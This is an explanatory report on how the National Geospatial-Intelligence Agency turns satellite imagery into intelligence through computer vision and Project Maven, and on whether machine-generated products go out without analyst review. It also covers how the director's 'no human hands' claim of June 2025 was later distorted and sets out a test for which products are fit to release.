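# Machine-Generated Intelligence Reports Without Analyst Review at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

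## How imagery becomes an intelligence report

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is the United States agency that analyses satellite and aerial imagery and makes maps and charts for the government and the armed forces. It produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is information about places and activity drawn from imagery, maps and location data. Traditionally, an analyst looks at the image and approves the resulting report. In June 2025 the agency's director said it was circulating products that "no human hands" had touched. A machine-generated product is a report or alert that reaches its readers without a person having checked that particular item. Whether it is sound depends largely on what a human reviewer would have done.

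NGA began in 1996 as the National Imagery and Mapping Agency and took its present name in 2003. It has about 14,500 civilian, military and contractor staff, according to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). It is a member of the Intelligence Community, the group of US intelligence agencies that the Director of National Intelligence oversees. It is also a combat support agency, a part of the Defense Department with a standing duty to support forces in the field. It holds both roles because policymakers and military commanders need the same images. A policymaker can use an image of a missile site to judge how far a foreign programme has come, while a commander can use it to locate the missile.

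NGA's capabilities guide lists three groups of consumers: national policymakers, warfighters and, when a lead federal agency asks, first responders to floods, fires and earthquakes. The combatant commander, the officer in charge of US forces for a region or function, is a main reader among the warfighters. About a quarter of NGA's workforce is based outside its Washington and St. Louis facilities, alongside the people it serves. Their needs differ a good deal. A study of a nuclear programme can take weeks and still be useful, while an alert that a missile launcher has moved may be out of date within an hour.

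### One image, step by step

In an invented example, NGA watches a foreign military airfield. The work starts before there is an image. Satellites cannot photograph everything at once, so NGA's collection staff weigh requests against one another, then direct government and commercial satellites. They also choose the sensor. A panchromatic sensor gives a detailed picture much like a black-and-white photograph, radar works at night and in almost any weather, and infrared shows heat. At this stage, a person adds the reason for looking. Someone expects a fighter squadron to arrive and asks for an image of the airfield on Tuesday morning.

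The next step is exploitation, the extraction of information from the image by finding, identifying or counting objects. The analyst sees fourteen aircraft-shaped objects, recognises twelve as fighters of a particular type from their wings, length and shadows, and dismisses the other two, a decoy and a wreck that has sat beside the runway for years. This kind of identification depends as much on memory of the place as on eyesight.

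When an analyst does the exploitation, finding and confirming the aircraft are nearly a single step. When software finds them, confirmation becomes a separate step in which an analyst reviews each result and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Machine-generated products skip this step, called per-item confirmation.

An analyst then writes the report. Twelve fighters are significant only if the number has changed, say from four last week, so the analyst compares the image with earlier ones, brings in other reporting (such as intercepted communications or a public notice of an exercise) and offers an explanation. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who became NGA's director in November 2025, sees the human contribution mainly in this interpretive work. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) covers a May 2026 speech in which she assigned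 volume, speed and pattern recognition to AI, and to people the ability to ask "What does this actually mean?" The analyst also states a level of confidence, based on the quality of the image, how far other sources agree and how many rival explanations remain.

A second person, often a more senior analyst, reviews the draft. Reviewers catch wrong dates and miscounted rows, but much of their work is checking inferences, such as whether the image shows a deployment or only aircraft.

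The last step is dissemination, which means sending the product to its readers. NGA's operations centre evaluates newly arrived GEOINT and passes it to decision-makers in the executive branch and to combatant commanders. An agency can automate dissemination without automating exploitation, or the reverse. For example, software may distribute a report that an analyst wrote. "Automated reporting" can therefore mean several different things, and a claim about it is hard to judge without knowing which steps people still performed.

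Every step takes analysts' time, and there is now more imagery than they can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. The figure appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would require about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year, roughly twice NGA's whole workforce. This somewhat overstates the need, because no agency wants a person to examine every square kilometre of ocean, but it shows why most imagery would go unseen without automation.

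In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2025) said that NGA's cloud storage exceeded 290 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and that the agency had delivered more than 325 million unclassified images to users across the government in 2024. His successor, Bredenkamp (2026), told a House subcommittee in April 2026, in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

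### Detections, scores and thresholds

NGA's main response is computer vision, software that finds objects in images. A computer-vision model learns from a large set of images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled each box "fighter aircraft", "fuel truck" or "ship". A training program repeatedly runs the images through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its boxes and labels come closer to the human ones. Labelling is slow. SpaceNews describes people annotating drone video frame by frame so that early models could follow vehicles across deserts.

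After training, engineers run the model on new images, a step called inference. GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* quotes Whitworth's summary of the whole process, from data and labels to a model, and then to "detections that we, as humans, can use". In a typical system, the software first cuts a large satellite image into tiles. For each tile, the model produces candidate boxes, with a score for each kind of object it was trained to detect. The software then removes duplicate boxes around the same object and converts the position of each remaining box into latitude and longitude. The resulting detection labels a place in an image as containing a given kind of object, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

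That score measures how strongly the pixels resemble the training examples. It is easily confused with the analyst's statement of confidence, but it doesn't reflect whether the aircraft is a decoy or whether another source contradicts the image. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance of being right only if someone has compared the model's scores with verified answers and found that they match.

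Two numbers describe how well a model does, and both are needed. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects really present that the model reports. Suppose that a set of airfield images contains 100 aircraft, and that the model reports 90 detections, of which 81 are aircraft and 9 are sheds and fuel trucks. Then

precision = 81 / 90 = 90 per cent

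recall = 81 / 100 = 81 per cent

The release threshold is the confidence score a machine result must exceed to be released. Raising it usually improves precision but always risks lowering recall. With a stricter threshold, the same model might report only 60 detections, 59 of them correct. Precision would then be 98 per cent, but recall would fall to 59 per cent. Readers would see almost no false detections, but the reports would omit about two in every five real aircraft.

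Having an analyst confirm each detection improves precision more than recall. An analyst who checks the 90 detections can strike out the 9 false ones, raising precision to nearly 100 per cent, but will find the 19 aircraft the model missed only by searching the image itself. Removing the check therefore lowers precision. How much it also lowers recall depends on whether analysts had been looking at whole images or only at the model's detections.

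In the first years of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which NGA's models descend, special operations troops tried out its software. During one live raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Yet the detections were wrong more than half the time, according to a Lawfare review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). That error rate was far too high to send out the detections without human review.

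The models have improved a great deal since. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA's overview of its programmes, lists among Maven's achievements better model accuracy, "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no precision or recall figure. In May 2025 Whitworth said that the time lag in running inference had improved by 80 per cent in a year. That is a gain in speed, which matters to a commander but has no bearing on whether a detection is right. NGA addresses accuracy through accreditation, its formal approval of a model for stated uses.

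### From detections to sentences

The simplest way to turn a list of detections into a report is to use a fixed template, a sentence with blanks that software fills from the data, such as "[Number] [object type] at [place], [time of image]." With the airfield's detections, this gives "12 fighter aircraft at Airfield A, 09:40, 3 May." A template is predictable and cannot add a motive or a trend, because it has no blank for either.

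However, the software passes on every error in the detections, and these errors are hard to notice in the report. If the model missed two of the twelve fighters, the sentence gives the count as 10 and looks just as authoritative. A count of zero is worse, because "no aircraft" might mean an empty airfield or a cloudy morning, and the software can distinguish the two only if the data include how much of the airfield was visible.

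A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, instead produces text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment as a likely continuation of the text so far. To write a report, it needs the detections (object, place, time, score) as input, perhaps with earlier reports and some instructions on style. It can then do part of the analyst's work at the writing stage, such as pointing out that the number of fighters has tripled since last week. CSIS recounts that Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. This freedom also allows a new kind of error. A language model can write that the fighters "deployed in preparation for an exercise" when nothing in its input mentions an exercise, so a fluent report can be wrong even when every detection in it is right.

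Neither method can add information that is missing from the data. A detection shows what kind of object is present but not which side it belongs to. Defense One (2025) quotes Whitworth as saying that "you need to have layers" to distinguish enemy from non-enemy, meaning other kinds of data in addition to the image.

NGA has been building towards both methods. Since May 2023 it has been developing the Analytic Services Production Environment (ASPEN), which covers the whole workflow from image to report and which Whitworth described as only partially based on AI. The capabilities guide lists "automated production and reporting" among ASPEN's goals. It also describes training models on millions of past NGA reports to improve, among other things, report writing, and Whitworth said in May 2025 that the agency was starting to do this with the best industry models. By then, NGA's Maritime Safety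 Office was already using text automation for its warnings to mariners, sorting 1,100 automated messages a day with 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors than before.

### The two Mavens

Most of NGA's detections come from NGA Maven, the agency's programme of computer-vision models that detect objects in imagery and video. It is often confused with the Maven Smart System, which is software built by the company Palantir and one of the places where people see those detections. The software shows them to military users on one map, along with other data. When a model finds a vehicle in a drone feed, for example, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Users can validate the model's labels there, so the map can show both boxes that a person has checked and boxes that nobody has.

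Both descend from Project Maven, which the Pentagon's intelligence office set up in April 2017, at first to help analysts with drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir then became the main contractor. The Pentagon divided the work in 2022. NGA took the geospatial part, including the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, took the rest. The inspector general says NGA took over its part in December 2022, while NGA says January 2023. On 7 November 2023 Maven became an NGA program of record, meaning an established programme with its own place in the defence budget.

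CDAO paid for the Maven Smart System's licences, but NGA still did much of the work of running it. In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that its "system administration, oversight, support activities, and related responsibilities" move from NGA to CDAO. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes the memo (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services). Under the memo, NGA also gives up its role as authorizing official, the authority that approves a system to run on defence networks. The software was to become a program of record in its own right by the end of September 2026.

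NGA almost certainly kept the models and the detections, though no official has published a list. The passages of the memo that DefenseScoop quotes concern only the Maven Smart System. Manson told the outlet that, on the memo's wording, nothing should in theory change for NGA's Maven, but that she meant to check. NGA referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to answer. Five weeks after the memo, Bredenkamp was still telling Congress that NGA's analysts use Maven's computer vision to "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence", and was asking for money for more such tools. Many commanders therefore read NGA's detections on an interface run by another organisation.

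Outsiders can see little of how well NGA manages its share of Maven. In February 2026, the NGA Office of Inspector General and its Pentagon counterpart issued a joint evaluation that credited the agency with significant progress in bringing Maven into its operations, but found no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities. The full evaluation is classified.

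In May 2025, Whitworth publicly described the scale as "the millions of detects we get a day". Checking one million of them at ten seconds each would take about 350 eight-hour shifts every day, not counting time spent writing. He also said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, working through more than 35 military tools, while CSIS attributes a figure of more than 20,000 to the Maven Smart System. Whitworth's wording suggests he was counting people who receive NGA's detections by any route. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, explained that by September 2026 every combatant command was using the Maven Smart System, and commanders who once waited hours for new satellite imagery were getting it in minutes with the detections already marked.

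## What NGA's leaders said in 2025 and what followed

The claim that NGA circulates intelligence no person has touched comes from a talk that Whitworth, then the agency's director, gave on 3 June 2025. He had been promoting AI in public for months, but he did not make this claim in his main speeches that March and May. Others have since changed the claim when repeating it, and one version dates the first such products a year too late.

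### Three speeches in 2025

On 10 March, at the Satellite 2025 conference in Washington, Whitworth said that NGA's theme for the year would be AI, or "NGAI". He announced three new management posts, according to *Greater Emphasis on AI at NGA*, published by AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence. Mark Munsell became director of AI standards. Trey Treadwell, the agency's chief acquisition executive, took charge of AI programmes. Joseph O'Callaghan, a retired Army colonel who had been instrumental in the 18th Airborne Corps's use of Maven, became director of AI mission. This put different people in charge of setting standards for models, buying them and putting them to use. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) reported that NGA's priorities also included more money for computing infrastructure and more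 trust and expertise in AI among its staff.

Whitworth came closest to the June claim when he described AI as "an entity that is not necessarily human" but is sometimes as productive as a person (Via Satellite, 2025). His remark was about output, and it would still be true if a person checked everything the AI produced.

On 21 May, Whitworth gave the keynote at the GEOINT Symposium in St. Louis, the field's big annual conference. He said that NGA had entered an "unchained phase" with AI and gave many examples of work that automation had sped up. The most striking was map-making, where the agency's tools deliver a map in 20 minutes, compared with about two months under the old system. NGA had used them to produce 7,500 new maps within eight weeks, enough to cover all of Latin America. He also announced that the agency had accredited its first two AI models.

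Whitworth said model accuracy "requires humans to train the machines to ensure that they're right", and he called warning and positive identification (establishing that an object is what it seems to be before anyone acts on it) "a no-fail mission". He did not announce reports that go out without review or mention a label for machine-made products. NGA's transcript stops where he invites questions, so he may have told the audience more.

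Thirteen days later he went much further at the Ash Carter Exchange, a defence conference that runs alongside a technology fair called the AI+ Expo. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, hosts both. The main source for his talk is *‘No human hands’* (Freedberg, 2025), which Breaking Defense published on 5 June.

Whitworth said that NGA had adopted a template that goes around machine-made products and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT". He added that "no human hands actually participate" in that template or in that dissemination. Readers learn from the template that the product is "100 percent machine-generated". Whitworth wanted the readers he named, combatant commanders, the defense secretary and the president, to know how the product was made so that they could assess it and perhaps ask questions. He also suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US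 intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely. An NGA spokesperson told Freedberg that software fills in the label from the details of each product, but that the agency could not release an image of the label or its full text.

Whitworth's remarks are good evidence that NGA was sending out at least some products whose content no person had checked, because "100 percent machine-generated" does not describe a product that a person helped exploit or disseminate. His exact wording still leaves some doubt about how much of the work the machines did. In the sentence about human hands, he named only the template and the dissemination. That sentence by itself would allow for an analyst who found and counted the aircraft before software added the label and sent the result. He also said that the label shows whether a machine handled the dissemination or the exploitation, so some labelled products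 may have had a person at one of those steps. His remarks do not show how many products went unchecked, since he gave no count, start date or example in the passages that Breaking Defense quoted.

He also did not mention language models there. Freedberg reasonably described the talk in the context of Maven's history, but Whitworth does not say in any of the quotations that the labelled products come from Maven.

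### How the claim became a forecast

ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, was the first to repeat the story. Its article, published within days, matched the original report in describing NGA's routine use of AI to generate products as already under way. The article relied on Breaking Defense, so it is not independent confirmation.

Politico gave a different account on 2 September 2025, reporting that Whitworth had announced in June that Maven "will begin to transmit" such intelligence to combatant commanders. The article treated products that NGA was already circulating as a future development, and presented a statement about NGA's products as one about Maven. It also described a plan to use large language models, but its source for that was an executive at Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor on the programme, not Whitworth.

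An online encyclopedia's article on Project Maven then combined all of this. According to the article, NGA's director claims that Maven will begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, using language models. The most likely explanation for the date is that an editor combined the month of the talk with Politico's future tense and arrived at the following June.

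The evidence supports Breaking Defense's account that NGA was already using the label. That account is the earliest and quotes Whitworth at length. He described the label as something NGA had "now adopted" and was "putting out". The spokesperson also explained how the labels work now. The encyclopedia applies the phrase "100 percent machine-generated" to a future launch, but Whitworth used it to describe what his readers were already receiving.

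Politico's version could still be partly true if NGA was planning a further step, such as reports that language models write and Maven delivers. The agency was preparing for something similar. In May, Whitworth had said that it was starting to train industry models on past NGA reports. NGA also says its primary goal is models that "will generate high-quality and useful detections and reports". But such a plan would be in addition to the products Whitworth described in June 2025, and would not make those products hypothetical.

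Anyone judging whether such releases are sound who mistakenly accepts the June 2026 date will start looking for unreviewed products a year late, and may take the lack of a grand launch that month as a sign of delay. They will also look for the wrong errors, because a language model can invent a motive for a deployment, whereas a fixed template can only pass on a bad count. Whitworth's quoted remarks do not establish which method NGA was using in 2025, and nothing he described requires a language model.

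### "No human hands" and the human in the loop

Whitworth qualified his claim in the same talk, asking for humility from both people and AI models. He said people have to accept that there is now too much data to manage without AI, and that in situations such as targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, the model may need "to be humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check".

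Read literally, that exception covers nearly everything NGA does. Whitworth had used the same three terms to sum up the agency's whole mission in *Transforming Terrain*, a public Council on Foreign Relations conversation in late 2024. He called warning "the big industrial piece of what we do". If an analyst had to double-check every product for targeting, warning or navigation, almost no products could carry the label.

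The answer is probably that Whitworth said a person "may" need to double-check in these fields, not that one always does. A routine count of ships in a harbour and an alert that a missile launcher has left its base could both be used for warning, but an agency might sensibly release the count unchecked and hold the alert for an analyst. Freedberg summarizes the point more broadly than the quotation does, writing that AI needs human help "to double-check its final output" without limiting this to particular situations. Anyone who read only the summary would think that people check every product, and the label would then make no sense.

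In June 2025, NGA officials also assured Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, that people still check the models' work. This can be true of the agency's usual practice even if a class of labelled products is exempt. It would be false only if the officials meant every product.

Much of the remaining confusion comes from the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a person takes part in what a machine does but does not specify at what stage. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an audience member asked Whitworth about accountability when AI is involved in decisions. "Accountability is still with a commander," he replied, and he described Maven as an aid to decisions, not a decision-maker. This places the human after the product is made, when someone decides what to do about it. A commander could therefore act on an alert that no analyst has seen and still fit Whitworth's description.

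In the June talk, he described a role for people before the product is made. He called them "coaches and mentors" to the models, and had in mind analysts, some with more than 40 years' service, whose intuition about images could help refine the software. That work is valuable and may well reduce errors, but it doesn't involve looking at the new image behind each report, so the coaches, like the commander, do not confirm each item.

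The CSIS explainer, written in 2026, well after the June talk, comes closer to contradicting Whitworth because it says analysts are responsible for "reviewing and validating AI-generated labels" in the Maven Smart System. But these labels are tags that models attach to objects on a user's screen, not finished products. Analysts can also be responsible for reviewing labels without having reviewed each one, and NGA does not have the staff to check millions of detections a day. CSIS also describes another feature of the same software, which Palantir's documentation credits with "auto-disseminating releasable products to partner networks", meaning the networks of allies. The system can therefore distribute products automatically even if people validate labels at another stage.

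These statements mostly concern different people at different steps, so they can all be true. They would conflict if NGA were releasing unreviewed products for targeting or warning in cases where a check was needed, and the public evidence does not rule that out. The readers Whitworth named are people to whom an agency sends important intelligence. In 2024 he said that analysts ordinarily work through the night and by about four in the morning have products ready for such readers, at some of the highest levels of government. He has not said publicly which machine-generated products now go to the same people, or how much weight they carry compared with the analysts' work.

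### NGA under Bredenkamp

Bredenkamp took over from Whitworth at a headquarters ceremony on 5 November 2025, during a government shutdown and "with little fanfare", according to ISS Tracker's *New NGA head makes industry debut at GEOINT Symposium 2026* (2026). She has since made AI even more central to the agency's plans, but has said little in public directly about unreviewed products.

Her fullest statement came at the GEOINT Symposium on 6 May 2026. She said NGA was finalising an AI framework, its "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", and would release it very soon. Breaking Defense reported that the framework would cover AI's governance and its use across the whole intelligence cycle. A rule on which products may go out without an analyst's check would belong in that framework.

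In the same speech she promised that humans would "remain in the loop on decisions that matter the most". This promise covers only the most important decisions, not products, so NGA could keep it and still release routine counts and alerts that nobody had checked.

She also spoke often about risk. A new Rapid Capabilities Office will take more risk in buying technology so that commanders run less risk in operations. Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) lists a "culture embracing risk" among her priorities for the workforce. The risk in buying is that a tool does not work, which is different from the risk of releasing a wrong report. Faster buying could make wrong reports more likely, however, if it leaves less time for testing.

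In other statements from 2026, NGA officials described machine output going to analysts first. In ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, Brett Markham, the deputy director, said the aim was to get information "from hours down to minutes in the hands of analysts", who could then quickly pass it to decision-makers. Bredenkamp told Congress in April that analysts were using Maven's detections to speed up their own work. She added that NGA was hiring and retraining people for "AI-enabled GEOINT production". In June, *Want to join NGA?* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the agency wanted recruits with AI skills and was giving its existing staff new training.

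Neither Bredenkamp nor Markham mentioned the label or unreviewed products in their written testimony, and neither topic appears in press accounts of her May keynote. This is weak evidence that anything has changed. Opening statements at hearings are short and largely about money, and the April hearing also had a closed session. A director who wants an "AI first" agency has no obvious reason to withdraw machine-generated products. More likely, the products have become routine, or officials prefer to discuss them in private.

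The demand for speed has continued. Markham (2026), in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*, told a House subcommittee on 25 March that combatant commands were asking for tools to "rapidly triage, exploit, and disseminate GEOINT". In the uses he described, people still worked alongside the software. In February, NGA analysts at US Indo-Pacific Command tried out AI tools during Keen Edge, an exercise with Japan and Australia. The previous October, after the remnants of a typhoon flooded parts of western Alaska, a joint response team used technology from NGA Maven to build a shared picture of the situation.

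Markham's figures are the most recent that NGA has given Congress, and none of them covers the number of machine-generated products or their readers. NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users, up from 20,000 the previous May, and fed more than 40 military tools, up from 35. These figures measure access to detections, so someone who opens a map with yellow boxes on it counts as a user even if they never receive a finished report. Combatant commands also told NGA that Maven had cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 per cent in some cases.

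Markham said that NGA had delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025, the same figure that Whitworth had given for 2024. The total may have barely changed, or someone may have reused the old number.

Markham said that automated tools for spotting changes, extracting features and recognising patterns "accomplish about 30 percent of basic analytic work". This is the closest thing to a measure of how much work machines have taken over from people, but he did not define basic work or say whether an analyst looks at the results before they leave the agency.

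## Choosing which products can go out unreviewed

NGA has not publicly named any type of product that it releases without an analyst's check, whether in Whitworth's June 2025 talk, its leaders' other published speeches or their testimony to Congress. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the "machine-generated GEOINT" label goes on ship counts, airfield reports or something else.

In *Sensing the Threat*, NGA's former director for analysis, Shelby Pierson (2026), considers computer vision mature for two jobs. One is change detection, which finds departures from a known baseline over a wide area, such as new construction at a base. The other is monitoring objects such as vehicles, ships or launchers across places and dates. Both produce output that fits a template (a place, an object, a number, a time), so they are the most likely sources of products that need no analyst. This is a guess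 based on what the technology does well, and Pierson does not say that NGA releases either kind of product unreviewed.

The same paper suggests that unreviewed products are a small share of NGA's output. It is current to January 2026, seven months after Whitworth's talk, and describes US intelligence and defence organisations as still relying mainly on people to scan images, identify objects and judge changes. Pierson wants machine-first detection to become the default and manual scanning to require justification. A former head of analysis would have little reason to argue for this if NGA had already made the change, although the paper went through prepublication review and might leave out a classified exception.

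A proposal from inside NGA also keeps people in the process. Gina Hurtado, who manages the agency's ASPEN imagery workflow, said that organisations now generate far more detections than analysts can validate, according to the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation's *Mission Focus* (2026). She suggested having a second model check the first, so that analysts review only the higher-confidence results. If NGA dropped the rest, it would save analysts' time and miss some real objects, but it would not release anything unchecked.

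### Targeting, warning and safety of navigation

The closest thing to a public rule is the exception Whitworth made for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation in the June talk that Breaking Defense covered. In those areas, he said, a person may need to double-check the model. He had explained the three terms at the Council on Foreign Relations the year before, and his explanations show why mistakes in those areas are serious.

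Targeting includes finding something that the commander's objectives and the laws of war allow US forces to attack. NGA then has to tell the commander how confident it is that the object belongs to the enemy and is not civilian. Computer vision is often too coarse for this. Pierson writes that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but targeting may require telling a Russian T-72 from a Russian T-90, because the difference can have legal consequences or affect the risk of escalation. Training images at that level of detail are scarce, and they go out of date when an adversary modifies or disguises its equipment.

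Warning means establishing what is normal at a place, looking for change and trying to predict what comes next. Whitworth said his daily meeting with analysts always opened with the same graphic, which showed what NGA knew and did not know about possible escalation, including to nuclear weapons. Safety of navigation covers the charts, maps and reference measurements that keep ships and aircraft from hitting things.

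In May 2025, a few weeks before the "no human hands" talk, Whitworth described a next stage for Maven in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*. Maven would notice anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that is suddenly very busy or idle. He said "you're always looking for some corroboration" to be sure of an identification, and that NGA needs this before it briefs a combatant commander or the president on a potential threat. That spring, he also told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that he wanted several overlapping sources behind an identification.

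Software can corroborate an image by matching it with a radar pass, which adds evidence but no human judgement. For the unexpected truck, this second source helps to establish that it is there. An analyst who double-checks the same image has no new evidence to work with, but may recognise a decoy and helps to establish whether the truck matters. A rule for releasing products should specify whether it requires corroboration, an analyst's check or both, and Whitworth has not specified this in his public remarks.

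His boundary is also hard to apply because it sorts products by purpose. The same airfield count can support a long-term study, a warning or a strike, and NGA may not know how the count will be used when it sends it out.

### Maps, ports and messages to mariners

NGA has described some of its other automated work in much more detail. The figures come from Whitworth's May 2025 keynote, and people still seem to be involved in most of that work.

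The 7,500 maps of Latin America came from NGA's Office of Geography. Whitworth called the output of the new tools "safe, usable, and readable" but did not say whether a cartographer looks at each map. NGA could have staffed such a check. At ten minutes a map, checking all 7,500 would take 1,250 hours, or about four people working full time for the eight-week project. Checking millions of detections a day would take far more people.

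The Analyst Assisted Safety of Navigation (A2SoN) tool gathers information about port infrastructure from commercial imagery, notices, maritime periodicals and port websites, then picks out features and events. It has cut data preparation time by 90 per cent. A person almost certainly still checks the results, since Whitworth described the tool as helping with "analytical decisions" and its name includes the words "Analyst Assisted".

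The Source Maritime Automated Processing System (S-MAPS) does similar work for NGA's warnings to mariners. It cuts the time needed to process information and prepare broadcasts by about 65 per cent. Analysts evidently still work with the system, because Whitworth said it had shortened their learning curve, but he did not say whether an analyst reads every warning before it goes out. Analysts could do so. At a minute each, the Maritime Safety Office's 1,100 automated messages a day would take about 18 hours to read, a little over two shifts. The time would be well spent, because S-MAPS cuts data-entry errors by 35 per cent, which leaves most of them, and a wrong digit in a latitude can put a hazard many miles from its true position.

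NGA has since sought more automation of this kind. In July 2026, it asked companies for AI that can detect changes worldwide and identify where its basic map data needs updating, with the aim of reducing manual analysis, as Bordoloi (2026) reported in CDO Magazine. If the people who maintain the map check each alert before changing anything, a false alarm would mostly waste their time.

None of these is clearly produced without human involvement. A2SoN and S-MAPS are both used for safety of navigation, so the signs that people are still involved fit the exception Whitworth described two weeks later.

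### A test for a candidate product

NGA has not published its criteria, so anyone judging a release needs their own. The six that matter most are the harm a false report would do, the harm a missed one would do, how soon an error would show, whether the reader can check the product, whether the action it prompts can be undone, and how stable the imagery is.

The possible harm from a false report and from a missed detection can favor opposite decisions about review. If a false report would do great harm, the agency has a reason to hold the product until someone has looked at it. If a miss would do great harm, the reason to hold it is weaker, because confirming the detections a system has made does little to find those it missed, and a true alert that waits an hour in a queue may be as useless as one never sent.

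An error is less serious if somebody will catch it in time. The next day's image may show that an airfield count was wrong, but a misplaced bridge can stay on a map for years until a driver needs it. Missed detections can also go unnoticed for a long time. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that most of NGA's "eureka moments" come well after the original image was taken, when a hint from another source sends analysts back to the archive.

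Readers can sometimes check a report themselves. Many could open a picture of the airfield through NGA's web service for commercial imagery, which has more than 400,000 users, but interpreting the picture is harder. Whitworth compared NGA's task to an airport passport camera's, where a willing traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the view. NGA looks for objects that fill a tiny fraction of one per cent and that someone is often trying to hide.

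Imagery is stable when the place, sensor, angle and season resemble those in the model's tests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. The models have changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to their accuracy today, but the size of the drop is still a good reason not to extend approval for clear weather to snow.

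It makes more sense to start with the action a product could prompt than to score the six answers and add them up, because stable imagery cannot make up for an action that nobody can reverse. If a product could prompt something irreversible before anyone else looks at the evidence, an analyst should check it first. Otherwise the decision depends on how quickly and easily errors come to light, and on whether the imagery still resembles the test images.

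The table applies the test to three invented products. A target nomination is a proposal that a commander attack a particular object or place.

| | Routine aircraft count at an airfield | Alert of unusual activity at a missile base | Target nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false report | Low: one bad point in a long series | High: alarm among senior leaders, perhaps a military response | Extreme: a strike on the wrong people |
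| Cost of a missed one | Low on most days | Extreme: no warning of an attack | Varies: the target may escape or turn up again |
| When an error would show | Usually with the next clear image | Within minutes if a second source exists, otherwise perhaps much later | Often only after the strike |
| Can the reader check it? | Often, with access to the image | Only with knowledge of the base's normal routine | Only with trained staff and enough time |
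| Can the reader undo the action? | Yes | At first, but less easily once forces move | No |
| Stability of the imagery | Good, apart from snow, cloud and hangars | Familiar place, but few past examples of the activity | Poor: targets move, hide and change appearance |
| Result | Release in normal conditions | Send to a duty analyst at once | Hold for an analyst |

The airfield count can go out unreviewed as long as conditions are normal. NGA could let software release counts that come from clear images and fall within the airfield's usual range, and send the others to an analyst. An analyst would then review a jump from four fighters to twelve. But if twelve fighters are present and the model detects only four, the count looks ordinary and goes out, so analysts would also have to check a sample of the ordinary counts.

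The missile base is harder because extra vehicles there might mean an exercise, an official visit or preparations for a launch, and the image alone may not show which. Real launch preparations are also rare, so even a good model could produce more false alerts than true ones. But the number of alerts should be manageable. Reviewing forty a day at ten minutes each would take an analyst under seven hours, although round-the-clock coverage would take several people. NGA can have both speed and review if software sends each alert to a duty analyst immediately. Whitworth said that analysts who spot an anomaly sometimes phone someone instead of typing a report, so a confirmed alert need not wait for a finished product. When no analyst can look in time, NGA could still send the reader an unconfirmed tip that suggests taking another image, which would waste one satellite pass if the tip is wrong.

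A target nomination fails almost every part of the test. The argument for sending one out unreviewed is that some targets may move before an analyst can check them. Whitworth ran relocatable targeting, which deals with such targets, at US Central Command during the Iraq war and called it one of the hardest things he had ever done. Yet the gains in speed that he reported in May 2025 came with people still in the process. A 20-person team at Fort Bragg, using both Mavens, matched the efficiency of an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In an exercise, another unit cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. Once the whole process takes minutes, an analyst's look at the image becomes one of the slowest steps left, and the pressure to drop it grows. But dropping it can save only a few more minutes, and may remove the last chance to notice that a vehicle identified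 as a launcher is actually a lorry.

### When a routine count becomes a target

A serious objection to releasing even the airfield count is that the test judges a product by the use NGA expects, but a commander can use it for something else. On the first day of a war, a commander could use a routine report of twelve fighters to choose bombing targets.

The software lets a user move quickly from detection to strike. CSIS describes public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available strike aircraft and other weapons by time, distance and fuel, and then orders the strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, describing this as "now actioning that target, all from one system".

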